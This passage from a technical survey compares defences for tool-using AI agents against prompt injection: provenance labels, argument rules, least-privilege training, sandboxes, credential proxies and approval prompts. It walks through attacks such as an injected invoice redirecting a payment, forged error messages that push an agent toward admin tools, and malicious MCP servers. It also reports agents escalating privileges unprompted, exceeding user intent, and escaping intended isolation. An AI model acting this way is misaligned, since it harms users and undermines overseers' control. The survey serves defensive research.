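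In those tests, with GPT-4o, attackers succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES with its policy switched off, and never with the policy on. These counts exclude cases that the researchers reclassified by hand, including three that AgentDojo had scored as successes against the full system. The labels also favoured the defence, because the researchers marked as untrusted every field that at least one AgentDojo attack targets, whereas an administrator has no list of the fields that attackers will use.

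The share of tasks completed without an attack was much lower than for an unprotected agent:

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policy | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with policy | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues stress that FIDES beats an ordinary agent under the same policy by about 8 points on average, which shows that hiding text in variables helps. The first row matters more to a company deciding whether to adopt the system, and it shows the average falling from about 84 to 50 percent. A better model recovers some of the loss. FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks with OpenAI's o1, because o1 handled the variables more reliably. The researchers note that each question to the quarantined model adds delay and uses more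 tokens, but they did not measure how much.

### Prompt Flow Integrity: asking the user about tainted arguments

Kim and colleagues hide untrusted data in much the same way. Their trusted agent receives only placeholders such as `#DATA0`, and an untrusted agent reads the text they stand for. Unlike the quarantined model in CaMeL, the untrusted agent may have its own tools. It calls them with a weaker access token that could, for example, allow web searches but no payments.

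When the trusted agent puts a placeholder into a call that the untrusted agent could not make, the system alerts the user. The alert shows the hidden value, its source and the argument it would fill. If the trusted agent took the Alder total from the invoice, the user would see the amount and its origin before the payment ran. The user can choose "Trust Always", which applies to later data with the same recorded attributes. If those attributes identify only the tool, a user who trusts one Alder invoice this way would also trust the doctored one next month.

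To test this, Kim and colleagues added attacks to AgentDojo that contain false information or phishing links but no commands. Across four models, attackers succeeded on 39 to 81 percent of tasks without the defence and on none with it. The researchers counted every alert as a blocked attack, which assumes that the user refuses whenever an attack triggers an alert. The system raised 1.49 alerts per task, compared with 4.11 for an agent that asks about every call.

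They also tested a version that hides untrusted data but doesn't check where it goes, modelled on an earlier system, f-secure. It completed 40.21 percent of tasks while withstanding the attacks, compared with 61.86 percent for the full system. Hiding the data prevented injected commands, but false data still reached the tools. The difference between the two scores is the best evidence in these papers for checking each argument's origin as well as isolating the model.

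The full system took 8.91 seconds per AgentDojo task on average, up from 5.45, and model fees rose by 88 percent. Kim and colleagues also analysed 108 tasks that an ordinary agent completed and theirs did not. In about three quarters of these tasks, the model had misused a placeholder or sent the untrusted agent a poor question.

### AgentCap: comparing arguments with trusted sources

Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, leave the agent as it is and put the check between it and its MCP servers. The model reads the whole invoice, including the attacker's paragraph. A wrapper records which values each source supplied and refuses a protected argument if only untrusted content supports it. The policy's author lists the protected arguments under `bound_params`. Adapted from their banking policy, the rule for Alder could be:

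```text
grant pay_invoice {
  intent: [pay_bill]
  requires: [get_invoice]
  ttl: 30s
  budget: 1
  bound_params: [payee_id]
}
```

If the call passes, the agent receives a signed token valid for one payment within 30 seconds. The agent must also hold a valid token for `get_invoice` and declare a permitted purpose. The declared purpose adds little protection, because the model writes it.

Comparing values is simpler than following them through a program, but a value from an untrusted source can also match trusted data. If the assistant had fetched the entire vendor register as trusted data, payee 9020 would be in it, and the number in the invoice would then have trusted support. CaMeL would still refuse the number, because the variable's tag would list the invoice as its source. With AgentCap, the register lookup should therefore return only Alder's entry.

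Suresh and Gao wrote a policy for each AgentDojo setting from the tool definitions and the descriptions of the users' tasks, and froze it before testing. They wrote no rules to detect particular attack texts. They also tested on InjecAgent, a benchmark with 1,054 attacks.

| Benchmark and model | Attack success without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Utility under attack without AgentCap | With AgentCap |
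|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 73.61% | 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0.00% | 75.68% | 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 74.10% | 62.24% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0.00% | 72.96% | 65.37% |

Without attacks, AgentCap lowered utility on AgentDojo by 3.1 points with GPT-4o and 7.2 points with GPT-5.4. With GPT-4o, it completed 78.35 percent of these tasks, compared with 68.04 percent for Progent, whose generated rules often blocked legitimate values that the policy model hadn't predicted. Each AgentCap check took less than 0.2 milliseconds and needed no extra model call.

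Freezing the policies prevented the researchers from adjusting them to the results. But the people who wrote them had read descriptions of the test tasks, and a company can't know in advance what its users will ask for. Each figure also comes from a single run.

The zeros for GPT-5.4 overstate how much the rules protect. Some of the attacks that succeeded with GPT-4o used arguments that the policy didn't protect, or fields that its author had left unlabelled. GPT-5.4 ran under the same policy, so those gaps were still open, and the newer model presumably resisted the attacks that used them. If an attacker is assumed to control the model, the GPT-4o results are a better guide to how well the rules work, though even they may be optimistic.

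AgentCap also keeps a trust score for each agent, which an attacker could exploit to block payments. Each refused call multiplies the score by 0.7. In the sample banking policy, a payment requires a score of at least 0.8, and agents start at 0.8. Under these rules as written, one refused call would lower a new agent's score to 0.56, and the agent would need about 79 normal outcomes before it could make a payment again.

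### The Alder payment

Under a rule that the payee must come from the register entry for the supplier the user named, the possible payee numbers fare as follows:

| Payee number | Origin | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 4471 | Register lookup for "Alder Supplies", the name in the user's request | Allowed |
| 9020 | Invoice text | Refused |
| 9020 | Register lookup for a supplier name found in the invoice text | Refused |

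With this rule, nobody has to predict that payee 9020 is dishonest, and no model has to notice that the invoice contains an instruction.

The amount is harder, because it can come only from the invoice. Nikolaou and colleagues' rule for `send_money` blocks the call if either the recipient or the amount is tainted, which would stop the Alder task at the payment. But Suresh and Gao's banking policy protects only the recipient, so the payment would go through with whatever total the invoice shows.

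Accepting the tainted amount is reasonable if a fixed limit also applies, since any overpayment goes to Alder, which can return it. Restricting the value to a whole number of cents up to 500 dollars leaves about 50,000 possible values, too few to carry a command. This doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker needs only one false amount. Tallam and Miller would require multi-factor approval for every money transfer. If the accounting server returned the clerk's figure as a separate trusted field, the strict rule could apply without stopping the task.

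As with Progent's rules, a duplicate payment to Alder would pass unless the policy also limits the number of payments.

### Labels that spread until everything is tainted

The most common objection is that cautious labelling eventually makes the agent useless. Labels only become more restrictive as values combine, which researchers call label creep. In tests by Costa and colleagues, reading one untrusted field tainted an ordinary agent's whole conversation, and the policy then cut its completion rate in banking from 98.8 to 37.5 percent.

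Variables and careful design both delay this. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports simulations that varied the number of agents, the connections between them and the division of tools. These choices strongly affected how far labels spread, but none fully prevented the loss of utility. The paper concludes that systems also need declassification, a controlled way to relax a label.

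The host can also estimate which inputs influenced a call and drop the labels of the rest. *Sightline* (2026) describes a method that removed 50.0 percent of the unnecessary labels on one small agent, with misses in 3.9 percent of episodes. In that test, no attack got past a policy on untrusted data. However, the host's rule would then usually hold rather than always, which is a poor choice for a payee number but may be acceptable for the wording of an internal email.

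Cautious tracking can also miss influence. Suppose the plan is to pay Alder today if the invoice is marked urgent. The payee and amount may be trusted, but the attacker decides whether the payment happens. Costa and colleagues deliberately leave such indirect flows uncontrolled, because blocking them would prevent too much ordinary work. *SPA* tracks them by giving every step inside a branch or loop the label of the data that controls that branch or loop, so labels spread further.

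*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compares FIDES-style tracking with another method, NeuroTaint, on 400 scenarios. The FIDES-style tracker missed 23 of 40 indirect flows and raised false alarms in 94 of 140 scenarios in which the untrusted data had no effect. NeuroTaint missed 3 and raised 1 false alarm. The researchers who ran the comparison also built NeuroTaint, so these results need independent confirmation, but they fit the limits that Costa and colleagues acknowledge.

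### Someone has to write the labels

Provenance rules need more preparation than rules on values. For every tool, the administrator has to decide which result fields are trustworthy and which arguments need protection, or review someone else's decisions, because a server's own labels would be no more reliable than its tool annotations. Tallam and Miller warn that a large organisation with hundreds of tools would have duplicated and inconsistent policies, and they recommend shared rules that many tools can import.

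How a system treats unlabelled data by default matters more than how much work the labelling takes. Kim and colleagues treat all tool results as untrusted unless someone has labelled them otherwise, so a forgotten label leads to an unnecessary alert. In AgentCap's tests, some attacks succeeded through fields that nobody had labelled.

Some tools have no arguments worth labelling. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that CaMeL and FIDES assume tools with meaningful operations, such as `pay_invoice`. When an agent controls a web browser through clicks and keystrokes, there is no payee argument for a rule to check. They describe ceLLMate, a system that instead checks the messages the browser sends to websites, which do contain the payee and amount. ceLLMate relies on the websites' developers to explain what the messages mean.

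### Tasks whose instructions are in the data

Provenance rules work badly for requests such as "do the tasks on my to-do list", because the agent has to act on a list that may be untrusted. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions. In FIDES, reading the file taints the conversation, and the policy then correctly blocks the payments. The right sequence of calls depends on data the agent finds during the task in 43.8 percent of the banking tasks, compared with 5.0 percent of the workspace tasks.

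One option is to let the document's contents determine which of a few permitted tasks the agent performs. In FIDES, the quarantined model could read an email and return one of `schedule_meeting`, `out_of_office_reply` or `forward_email`. An attacker could trigger the wrong task but couldn't add a new one. This works for routine tasks but not for a to-do list that could contain anything.

The alternative is endorsement, in which a person declares untrusted text trustworthy. Kim and colleagues' trusted agent can ask to treat a document as instructions, and the system passes on the text only after the user approves. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) also recommends endorsement and cites work that reduces the number of approval requests by planning around tainted data. But an endorsement covers all the text the user approves. If an attacker has added one line to a long to-do list and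 the user misses it, that line becomes as trusted as the rest.

### Data that misleads without giving a command

A label records where a value came from, not whether it is true. A rule based on labels can still block a false payee number printed in the usual box on an invoice, because it blocks any number from that source, whether or not the invoice also contains a command. It can't help when the agent has to use the untrusted value. Costa and colleagues give the example of a request to summarise three emails and send the result to a colleague. One of the emails could make the quarantined model produce an empty summary, and a policy that accepts an untrusted message body would let the agent send it. A stricter policy would block the message, but it would also block every accurate summary of an outsider's email.

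Trusted sources can be wrong too. If an attacker persuades a clerk to change Alder's bank details in the vendor register, the assistant will look up the right supplier and still send the money to the attacker, even though every label is correct.

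## Limits placed in the model or in its surroundings

The limits described so far all check a proposed tool call, and each can fail if someone leaves an argument unprotected or enters a wrong account in the vendor register. Some researchers train models to prefer the least powerful tool that will do the job, to reduce the number of dangerous calls they propose. Others assume that some bad calls will get through, and restrict the files, network connections and credentials that a tool can use while it runs.

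### How often agents pick a stronger tool than they need

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from ToolPrivBench, a test of whether agents choose tools with more privileges than they need. A university asks an agent to enrol a student in a biology course. The agent calls the ordinary enrolment tool, which returns an error because the service is briefly unavailable. Instead of trying again, the agent calls `admin_force_entry_tool`, which enrols the student without the usual checks.

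ToolPrivBench has 544 scenarios in eight fields, including databases, healthcare and cloud infrastructure. In each scenario, the agent gets a request, three standard tools and three more powerful ones that, for example, use administrator rights or skip an approval step. Any of the six can complete the task, so the agent never needs a stronger tool. Two language models and then human reviewers checked this. The first call to each standard tool fails with a temporary error and the second succeeds, while the stronger tools work on the first call.

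An agent fails a scenario if, within five turns, it uses a stronger tool before it has tried all three standard ones. Six of the eleven models failed more than 30 percent of the scenarios. Qwen3-8B failed 64.9 percent and Llama-3.1-8B failed 55.9 percent; both are small models that companies can run themselves. GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each failed less than 10 percent.

Most of GPT-5.2's bad choices followed a temporary failure. It started with a stronger tool in 5 scenarios, but switched to one in another 13 after trying one standard tool and in 35 after trying two. Models also skipped checks or used administrator rights more often than they acted on more records than the task required. For Qwen3.5-397B, the rates were 45.7 percent for skipping checks, 42.4 percent for using administrator rights and 13.1 percent for acting on too many records.

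These figures leave out some unnecessary escalations. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* that an agent still passes if it turns to a stronger tool after each standard tool has failed once, even though a retry would have worked.

An administrator who knew that the standard tools were always enough could remove the other three. The model's preference matters when an agent needs the stronger tools for some tasks but not for the current one, and nobody has written a rule to tell those tasks apart.

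### What instructions and training change

The easiest remedy is an instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that a developer gives the model before any request. Yang and colleagues told agents to use the minimum permissions and to retry at the same level before escalating. The instruction helped, but less after several calls had failed.

General safety training did not reliably reduce over-privileged tool choices. AgentAlign, a method that teaches models to refuse harmful requests, cut Qwen2.5-7B's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9 to 6.7 percent, but the model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4 to 60.7 percent. Refusing harmful requests and choosing narrow tools for legitimate ones are evidently different skills.

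Yang and colleagues therefore trained models for the second skill. The models first learned from 1,994 example sessions and then practised in simulated tasks, with a reward for each attempt:

| What the agent did | Base reward |
|---|---|
| Completed the task with standard tools only | 1 |
| Tried every standard tool first, but didn't complete the task with them alone | 0.3 |
| Used a stronger tool before trying every standard one | −1 |
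| Anything else | 0.1 |

After training, Qwen3-8B made over-privileged choices in 27.0 percent of scenarios, down from 64.9 percent. The lowest rate, from a 4-billion-parameter model that reasons before it answers, was still 18.9 percent. The models kept at least 95.8 percent of their scores on tests of general ability.

To show agents how powerful each tool was, Parkinson and colleagues added a note to every tool description with a class (read, write or administer) and a rating from 1 to 10. They ran all 544 scenarios on eight models. The notes cut over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, while notes about response time had no such effect. But on most models, the notes alone mainly delayed escalation until each standard tool had failed once. Combining the notes with an instruction worked better. In the most successful case, the share of tasks completed without any stronger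 tool rose from 18.8 to 51.1 percent.

MCP's tool annotations could carry such notes, but these annotations are only hints from the server, so the administrator would have to supply or check them. Parkinson and colleagues found no earlier evaluation of whether agents use the existing annotations.

Both of these studies used simulated tools, and one successful call was enough to finish a task. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model on 1,500 tasks with working command lines and MCP services. They scored each action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority:

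- changing data
- running code
- reaching outside systems
- reading secrets
- affecting many things at once
- making lasting changes

Each task had a score for the authority it required, and the training penalised only the excess:

excess = max(authority used − authority required, 0)

The formula applies to each kind separately, so an agent that had to change a file could do so without penalty but would lose reward if it also read a password.

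After training, the share of attempts on 500 new tasks that succeeded without excess authority rose from 64.36 to 98.48 percent. Most of that gain came from completing more tasks. Tu and Tu's counts imply that the untrained model completed about 69 percent of attempts and the trained one 99 percent, while successful attempts with excess authority fell from 4.56 to 0.79 percent of all attempts. Tu and Tu picked the best of three training runs. On a smaller set of tasks, that run scored 97.63 percent and the other two about 86 percent, so another team should expect a result below 98.48 percent.

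### What the preference is worth under attack

Training a model to prefer the least powerful tool does not help Alder Supplies, because the accounting server has only one payment tool. An assistant that pays 4,800 dollars to payee 9020 is already using the least powerful tool that can make a payment.

The preference might help if the server also offered, say, `admin_payment_override`. But the scenarios in ToolPrivBench contain no attacker. Models escalate after an error message, and an attacker could exploit this because an error message is only text in the context. For example, the attacker could write in an invoice that the normal payment service is down and that the agent should pay suppliers with the override tool. Neither Yang and colleagues nor Parkinson and colleagues tested such a forged error.

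Tu and Tu did train on hostile material, including injected instructions and secrets planted as bait. On kinds of tasks that weren't in the training data, the untrained model went for the bait 79 times and tried 52 forbidden reads, while the trained model did neither. This is the best evidence here that such training can protect a model against some attacks. But the researchers generated the tasks from their own templates, and an attacker who studies the trained model can keep trying until something works. Tu and Tu conclude that the training doesn't replace permission checks and sandboxes.

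An agent's restraint can also depend on small changes in wording. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews an experiment that measured how often coding agents take harmless but unrequested actions. When the researchers deleted the sentence stating what the agent was authorised to do, Claude Code's rate of such actions rose from 0.0 to 17.1 percent.

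A model's own preference for less powerful tools gives no protection under the pessimistic threat model from the opening section. But it helps against ordinary mistakes and weak attacks, because an agent that rarely uses its strongest tools has fewer chances to do serious damage with them.

### Confining files and network connections

A local MCP server normally runs with the permissions of the user who started it. It can read that user's files and contact any address, regardless of how its tools are described. A sandbox removes most of this access. The operating system checks each attempt to open a file or connection, so the same limits apply regardless of the tool's arguments or why the model called it.

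Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code limits file access to configured folders and sends network traffic through a proxy that allows only listed domains. According to Anthropic, these restrictions also cover any scripts and programs that a command starts, so an administrator doesn't have to anticipate every command. The `ping` attack described earlier would have failed in a container with no network connection of its own, because the address lookup could not have carried the stolen keys out.

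A sandbox needs to restrict both file access and network connections. Even with file limits, a misled agent can send out whatever it is allowed to read unless the sandbox also limits its connections. Unrestricted file access lets the agent damage files anywhere on the computer or change a setting that weakens the sandbox later.

Sandboxes differ in how hard they are to escape. A container gives a program its own view of files and network connections but shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with everything else on the machine, so a flaw in the kernel could let the program out. gVisor puts another layer of software between the program and the kernel, which makes the program somewhat slower. A virtual machine runs a separate kernel, although it still depends on the software that manages the virtual machines. The overhead of these stronger sandboxes has fallen. According to Anthropic,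 Firecracker can start a small virtual machine in under 125 milliseconds.

Configuration errors may matter as much as sandbox escapes. Anthropic warns that, by default, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox if the sandbox cannot start, for example because a package is missing. It shows a warning, but an unattended agent keeps running. A company that relies on the sandbox should turn on `sandbox.failIfUnavailable`, which stops the run if the sandbox cannot start.

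Network rules have gaps too. The proxy in Anthropic's sandbox normally checks the name of the site a program asks for and doesn't decrypt the traffic, so a program may be able to name an allowed site and reach another. An agent can also send data to any allowed site. If a public file-sharing service is allowed, an attacker can open an account there to receive the data.

The NSA recommends isolating each tool with the operating system's security features and explicitly denying servers access to any files or internal networks they don't need. It also recommends an outgoing proxy that lists specific web addresses and access methods, which is narrower than a list of domains.

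### AgentBound: declared permissions for MCP servers

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) adapts Android's app permissions to MCP servers. Each server comes with a manifest, a short file that lists the capabilities it needs, such as reading files, running commands or opening network connections. Before the server starts, the user approves the specific resources it may use, such as one folder or one web address. AgentBound then runs the unmodified server in a container and blocks access to everything else.

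For a local accounting server, the manifest might list `mcp.ac.network.client` and `mcp.ac.system.env.read`. The user would then approve the accounting system's address and the one setting that holds its key. The server could not read the user's documents or contact another address, even if an attacker had rewritten its code.

The researchers tested whether language models could write the manifests. They took the 300 servers with the most GitHub stars from PulseMCP, a directory of about 6,000, and could download 296. For each server, one model read the code and drafted five manifests, and another merged them. They found that 83.1 percent of servers need outgoing network access and 74.1 percent need to read files. A list of capabilities alone therefore rules out little, and most of the protection comes from the specific addresses and folders the user approves.

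Bühler and colleagues report that 80.9 percent of the manifests were correct, based on reviews by the servers' developers. They asked the developers of 96 servers for reviews, but 74 percent didn't answer. The published percentages correspond to 17 acceptances and 4 rejections, so the figure covers about 21 servers, not 296.

In a second, more informative check, two of the researchers wrote manifests by hand for 48 servers. The generated manifests agreed with these on 787 of 816 capabilities (96.4 percent) and were identical for 28 of the servers. In 23 of the 29 differences, the generated manifest lacked a capability, which may stop a server from working but doesn't give it excess access. However, these servers were popular and presumably honest. A model that reads a dishonest server's code might list whatever capabilities the attacker wants.

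The researchers also ran malicious servers, most of them from two public collections. One was a maps server that quietly switched from Google's address to an attacker's, and AgentBound blocked the connection. AgentBound stopped nine attacks in all, which is too few to estimate a general success rate. It added a negligible delay of under a millisecond per operation and a few hundred milliseconds when a server starts.

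AgentBound installs the server's package before it applies the network restrictions, so a malicious package that runs code during installation could send out anything the container can already read.

### Keeping the credential away from the agent

Even a well-confined accounting server still holds the key to the accounting system. If an attacker gets the key, they can use it from their own computer, where none of the company's restrictions apply. A credential proxy, which runs outside the sandbox, prevents this:

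1. The agent or server sends its request to the proxy without a key.
2. The proxy checks the destination and may also limit the size and number of requests.
3. If the request passes, the proxy adds the key and forwards it.
4. The proxy returns the response and records the exchange.

*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes such a proxy for a healthcare company's agents. An audit had found keys in start-up scripts and in configuration files that any user of the machine could read. An attacker who takes over an agent can still send requests through the proxy but cannot copy the keys. *Agyn* (2026) presents a simpler arrangement, in which each MCP server runs in its own container and only that container receives the server's key. The model's program never has the key, but a compromised server still would. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) extends the proxy to remote logins over SSH, but offers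 only a prototype and a plan for testing it.

The proxy has to decrypt an encrypted request before it can add a key, so the administrator must make the agent's environment trust the proxy's certificate. Some programs also ignore proxy settings and try to connect directly. An MCP server outside the sandbox avoids both problems because it can make the authenticated request itself.

A proxy can also limit what an agent does with a key that is too broad. Latchkey, the subject of Imbue's *Fine-grained HTTP permissions for AI agents* (2026), checks each web request against a JSON schema. In Imbue's example, an agent may create entries in a note-taking service but not read existing ones, although the service's key allows both. The user keeps these rules in a read-only file. An agent that can run commands as the same user could make the file writable, and Imbue recommends adding a sandbox and a separate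 gateway if the agent may be hostile.

### A wrong payment on a permitted connection

If the misled assistant tries to pay 480 dollars to payee 9020, the request goes to the accounting system's usual address, in the usual form, and the proxy adds a valid key. A sandbox or a network rule can't distinguish it from the 180-dollar payment to Alder. Bühler and colleagues ran into this problem in their tests. A malicious clock server's tool description contained an instruction to redirect cryptocurrency transfers made through a different server. AgentBound couldn't stop the attack, because the transfer went to a permitted address and only the recipient had changed.

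A proxy that refused the wrong payee or amount would only be applying an argument rule in a different place. A key with narrower permissions can reduce the loss without such a rule. If the accounting system can issue a key with a daily limit of $600, that limit holds even if the host, the proxy and the model all fail.

Sandboxes protect best against the opposite problem, a tool that does something not visible in its arguments. The maps server's calls looked normal, so a policy check on tool names and arguments would have allowed them. Confinement is therefore essential for servers from strangers and for agents that run code, but less useful for a hosted payment service that the company already trusts.

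Confinement can also fail outright: in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents under test had reached outside systems despite intended isolation.

### Evidence that would settle the division of work

Nobody yet knows how much each layer contributes. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of agents that run code and found that none of the five on isolation or the six on access control compared the two approaches on a shared benchmark. Each team tested its own defence against attacks it had chosen, so a reader can't tell whether sandboxes and permissions stop the same attacks.

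A useful experiment would run the same tasks and attacks under all eight combinations of training, argument rules and confinement, with each switched on or off. The attacker should know which defences are active and be able to adapt to them. The most important results for each layer would be the number of attacks that only it stops and the legitimate tasks it blocks.

Such a test would need several kinds of attack, since the choice of attacks could determine which type of limit performs best. Attacks that redirect payments favour rules on tool arguments, while malicious server code favours sandboxes. Forged error messages would show whether the model keeps a trained preference under attack. A second set of runs should assume that the attacker controls the model completely.

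Companies would also need figures from ordinary deployments, because a laboratory test of a correctly configured sandbox doesn't measure how often sandboxes fail to start, how many domains administrators end up allowing, or how often a key grants more access than its task requires.

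## Whether users can judge the calls they are asked to approve

Most of the designs described so far leave the hard cases to a person. Progent, DRIFT and Prompt Flow Integrity all do this, and their best security results depend on the person answering well.

Asking the user makes sense because only the user knows what the request meant. If the Alder invoice is for 480 dollars instead of the usual 180, no rule can determine whether the company ordered more this month, but the user may remember. Wu, Yang and colleagues also argue, in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, that people need permissions in order to have meaningful control over their data, even when nobody is attacking them. Under the MCP specification, a human should be able to deny any call. But the NSA points out that, according to the protocol's own documentation, MCP "cannot enforce these security principles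 at the protocol level".

A user's knowledge protects the company only if an approval prompt appears, shows what the call will do, and gets the user's attention.

### How people respond to approval prompts

The largest measurement comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers and told them they were taking part in a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer.

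Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue therefore makes people worse at judging commands, but it isn't the main problem. Even testers early in a session approved about five in six of the dangerous commands, so showing fewer prompts would not be enough.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing approval prompts with an automatic check, so an independent replication would be valuable. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, which probably made them less careful than someone spending their employer's money. But the planted commands were obviously dangerous, whereas a payment to payee 9020 looks like any other. The 13.6 percent could therefore be too low or too high for the Alder case.

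Approval rates are weaker evidence. Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, up from 93 percent in Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic takes the high rate as a sign that many users click without reading, but a perfectly attentive user would approve just as many if 97 percent of the prompts were for harmless commands. Users do reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, though many of those rejections are probably about the plan's quality, not its safety.

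Many users also arrange to see fewer prompts. In June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that allows some shell commands without asking. Some of these rules cover any Python program, which in practice permits almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. A separate Anthropic study found that full automatic approval rises from roughly 20 percent of new users' sessions to over 40 percent as users gain experience, according to a summary from CFA UK, an association of investment professionals. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, which suggests that they supervise the whole run instead of each step. That can work for code, which they can restore from an earlier version, but an interruption after a payment comes too late to stop it.

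Sandboxes can safely remove many prompts. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced a sandbox for Claude Code that cut prompts by 84 percent in the company's internal use. That figure doesn't show whether people judged the remaining prompts any better. It also has little bearing on MCP, because the sandbox covers shell commands, while according to Anthropic's documentation, MCP servers run directly on the user's machine.

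Wu and colleagues studied permissions for data instead of commands. They asked 205 people what an assistant could share in imagined situations involving health, finance and entertainment. Participants often granted too much or too little access, but their choices were fairly consistent within a context. A model trained on these choices predicted them with 85.1 percent accuracy. Such a model could answer routine prompts for a user, but it also learns people's mistakes, so a model trained on users who approve 97 percent of commands would mostly approve them too.

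InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that safety should depend on fixed limits on files, networks and programs, and not on prompts or the model's behaviour alone. This is an opinion about design, but the experiment with the testers supports it.

### A classifier in place of the user

Anthropic's automatic check, a language model that classifies each risky action before it runs, blocked 89 percent of the same dangerous commands, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers stopped 6 that the check allowed.

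The classifier does less well on actions that an agent took in real work. In an earlier test, it missed 17 percent of 52 cases in which Claude Code had gone beyond what an employee wanted. In the cases it missed, it usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary tool calls.

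Anthropic protects the classifier from injected text by showing it only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, not the tool results. An attacker's paragraph in the Alder invoice therefore could not mislead it directly. But if the user asked only to "pay this month's Alder invoice", the classifier couldn't determine whether 4471 or 9020 was Alder's number, because that information is in a tool result. A rule can determine this by comparing the payee with the vendor register.

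Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A misled agent that keeps trying can therefore reach a human reviewer again, and that reviewer may be tired. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

### Standing approvals

A standing approval is permission that a user gives for one call and the system reuses for later calls, usually because the user chose "always allow". It reduces the number of prompts but gives up complete mediation, the principle that every access must be checked.

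When a user permanently approves a command, the agent often stores a much broader permission than the user saw. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Consent Outlives Context*, analysed the approval code of eight coding agents. If a user of Google's Gemini CLI permanently approves `chmod 644 note.txt`, which changes one file's access rights, the program stores permission to run `chmod` with any arguments. Goose, an open-source agent, stores only the name of the tool. OpenAI's Codex stores the beginning of the command, but not the project or task the user had in mind.

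These permissions add up quickly. The researchers ran ordinary programming tasks, stored the resulting approvals, and checked whether other actions that would have needed a prompt at the start still did. After one task, Goose allowed all of them without asking. After 64 tasks, Gemini CLI allowed 84 percent and Codex 12 percent.

To see what an attacker gains from this, Zhang and colleagues used 508 attack cases from AgentDojo:

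1. For each case, they drew up to 64 harmless tasks without considering which permissions the attack needed.
2. They stored an approval for every call in those tasks that changed something.
3. They then ran the attack. A call that changed something went through if a stored approval or the current task covered it, and was otherwise withheld.

An attack succeeds only if the model proposes the harmful call, the call runs without a prompt, and the call achieves the attacker's goal:

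P(success) = P(attempt) × P(no prompt | attempt) × P(success | no prompt)

With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and approvals stored by tool name, the result after 64 tasks was 0.408 × 0.995 × 0.687, or 27.9 percent. With no stored approvals, it was zero because the test blocked every call that needed a new approval. The model attempted the harmful call about equally often in both conditions, so almost all of the increase came from stored approvals letting calls run without a prompt.

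The researchers then varied how much detail each approval kept. The table gives the range for the four models that the attacks noticeably affected, with examples from the office assistant.

| What the stored permission covers | Attack success after 64 tasks | What could still run without a prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | 11.4–35.1% | A payment to anyone, after one to Alder |
| The tool and a wider group, such as an email domain | 1.6–11.6% | An email to any colleague, after one to Priya |
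| The tool and the exact recipient, file or account | 1.2–3.9% | Another payment to Alder, weeks later |
| What Progent's first policy allows for the current task | 0–0.9% | Anything that policy left open |
| The exact recipients, files and accounts that the current task needs | 0% | A second payment to Alder during the task |

The other two models, Llama 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 5, stayed at or near zero because they rarely proposed the harmful call.

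The zero in the last row doesn't show that tying approvals to a task stops every attack, because all the attacks chosen needed an action outside the current task. The exact level records recipients and accounts but not amounts, so a user's approval of 180 dollars for Alder would also have covered 4,800 dollars.

Even an exact match can be unsafe if the same command now does something else. In 55 further cases on real coding agents, Zhang and colleagues left an approved command unchanged but altered something it depended on, such as a program or library. Stored approvals raised attack success by an average of 24.9 percentage points across Codex, Gemini CLI and Goose. MCP tools that take handles have the same weakness. After a user approves `submit_batch("batch_k82x")`, an attacker could add a payment to the batch without changing the approved string. Zhang and colleagues recommend storing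 the facts the approval depended on, in this example the list of payments, and asking again when they change. They leave open how a host could identify those facts for an arbitrary tool.

Whether prompts protect anyone depends on how often they appear as well as on how people answer them:

share of attempted attacks that users stop = *q* × *d*

where *q* is the share of attempted attacks that trigger a prompt and *d* is the share of those prompts that the user refuses. With nothing stored, *q* is 100 percent in the AgentDojo test, and a user who refused 13.6 percent of the time would stop about one attempt in seven. With GPT-4.1 and 64 tasks' worth of tool-level approvals, *q* is 0.5 percent, so even a perfect reviewer would stop almost nothing. These figures come from different experiments, so the result is only illustrative, but it shows why "always allow" can matter more than inattention.

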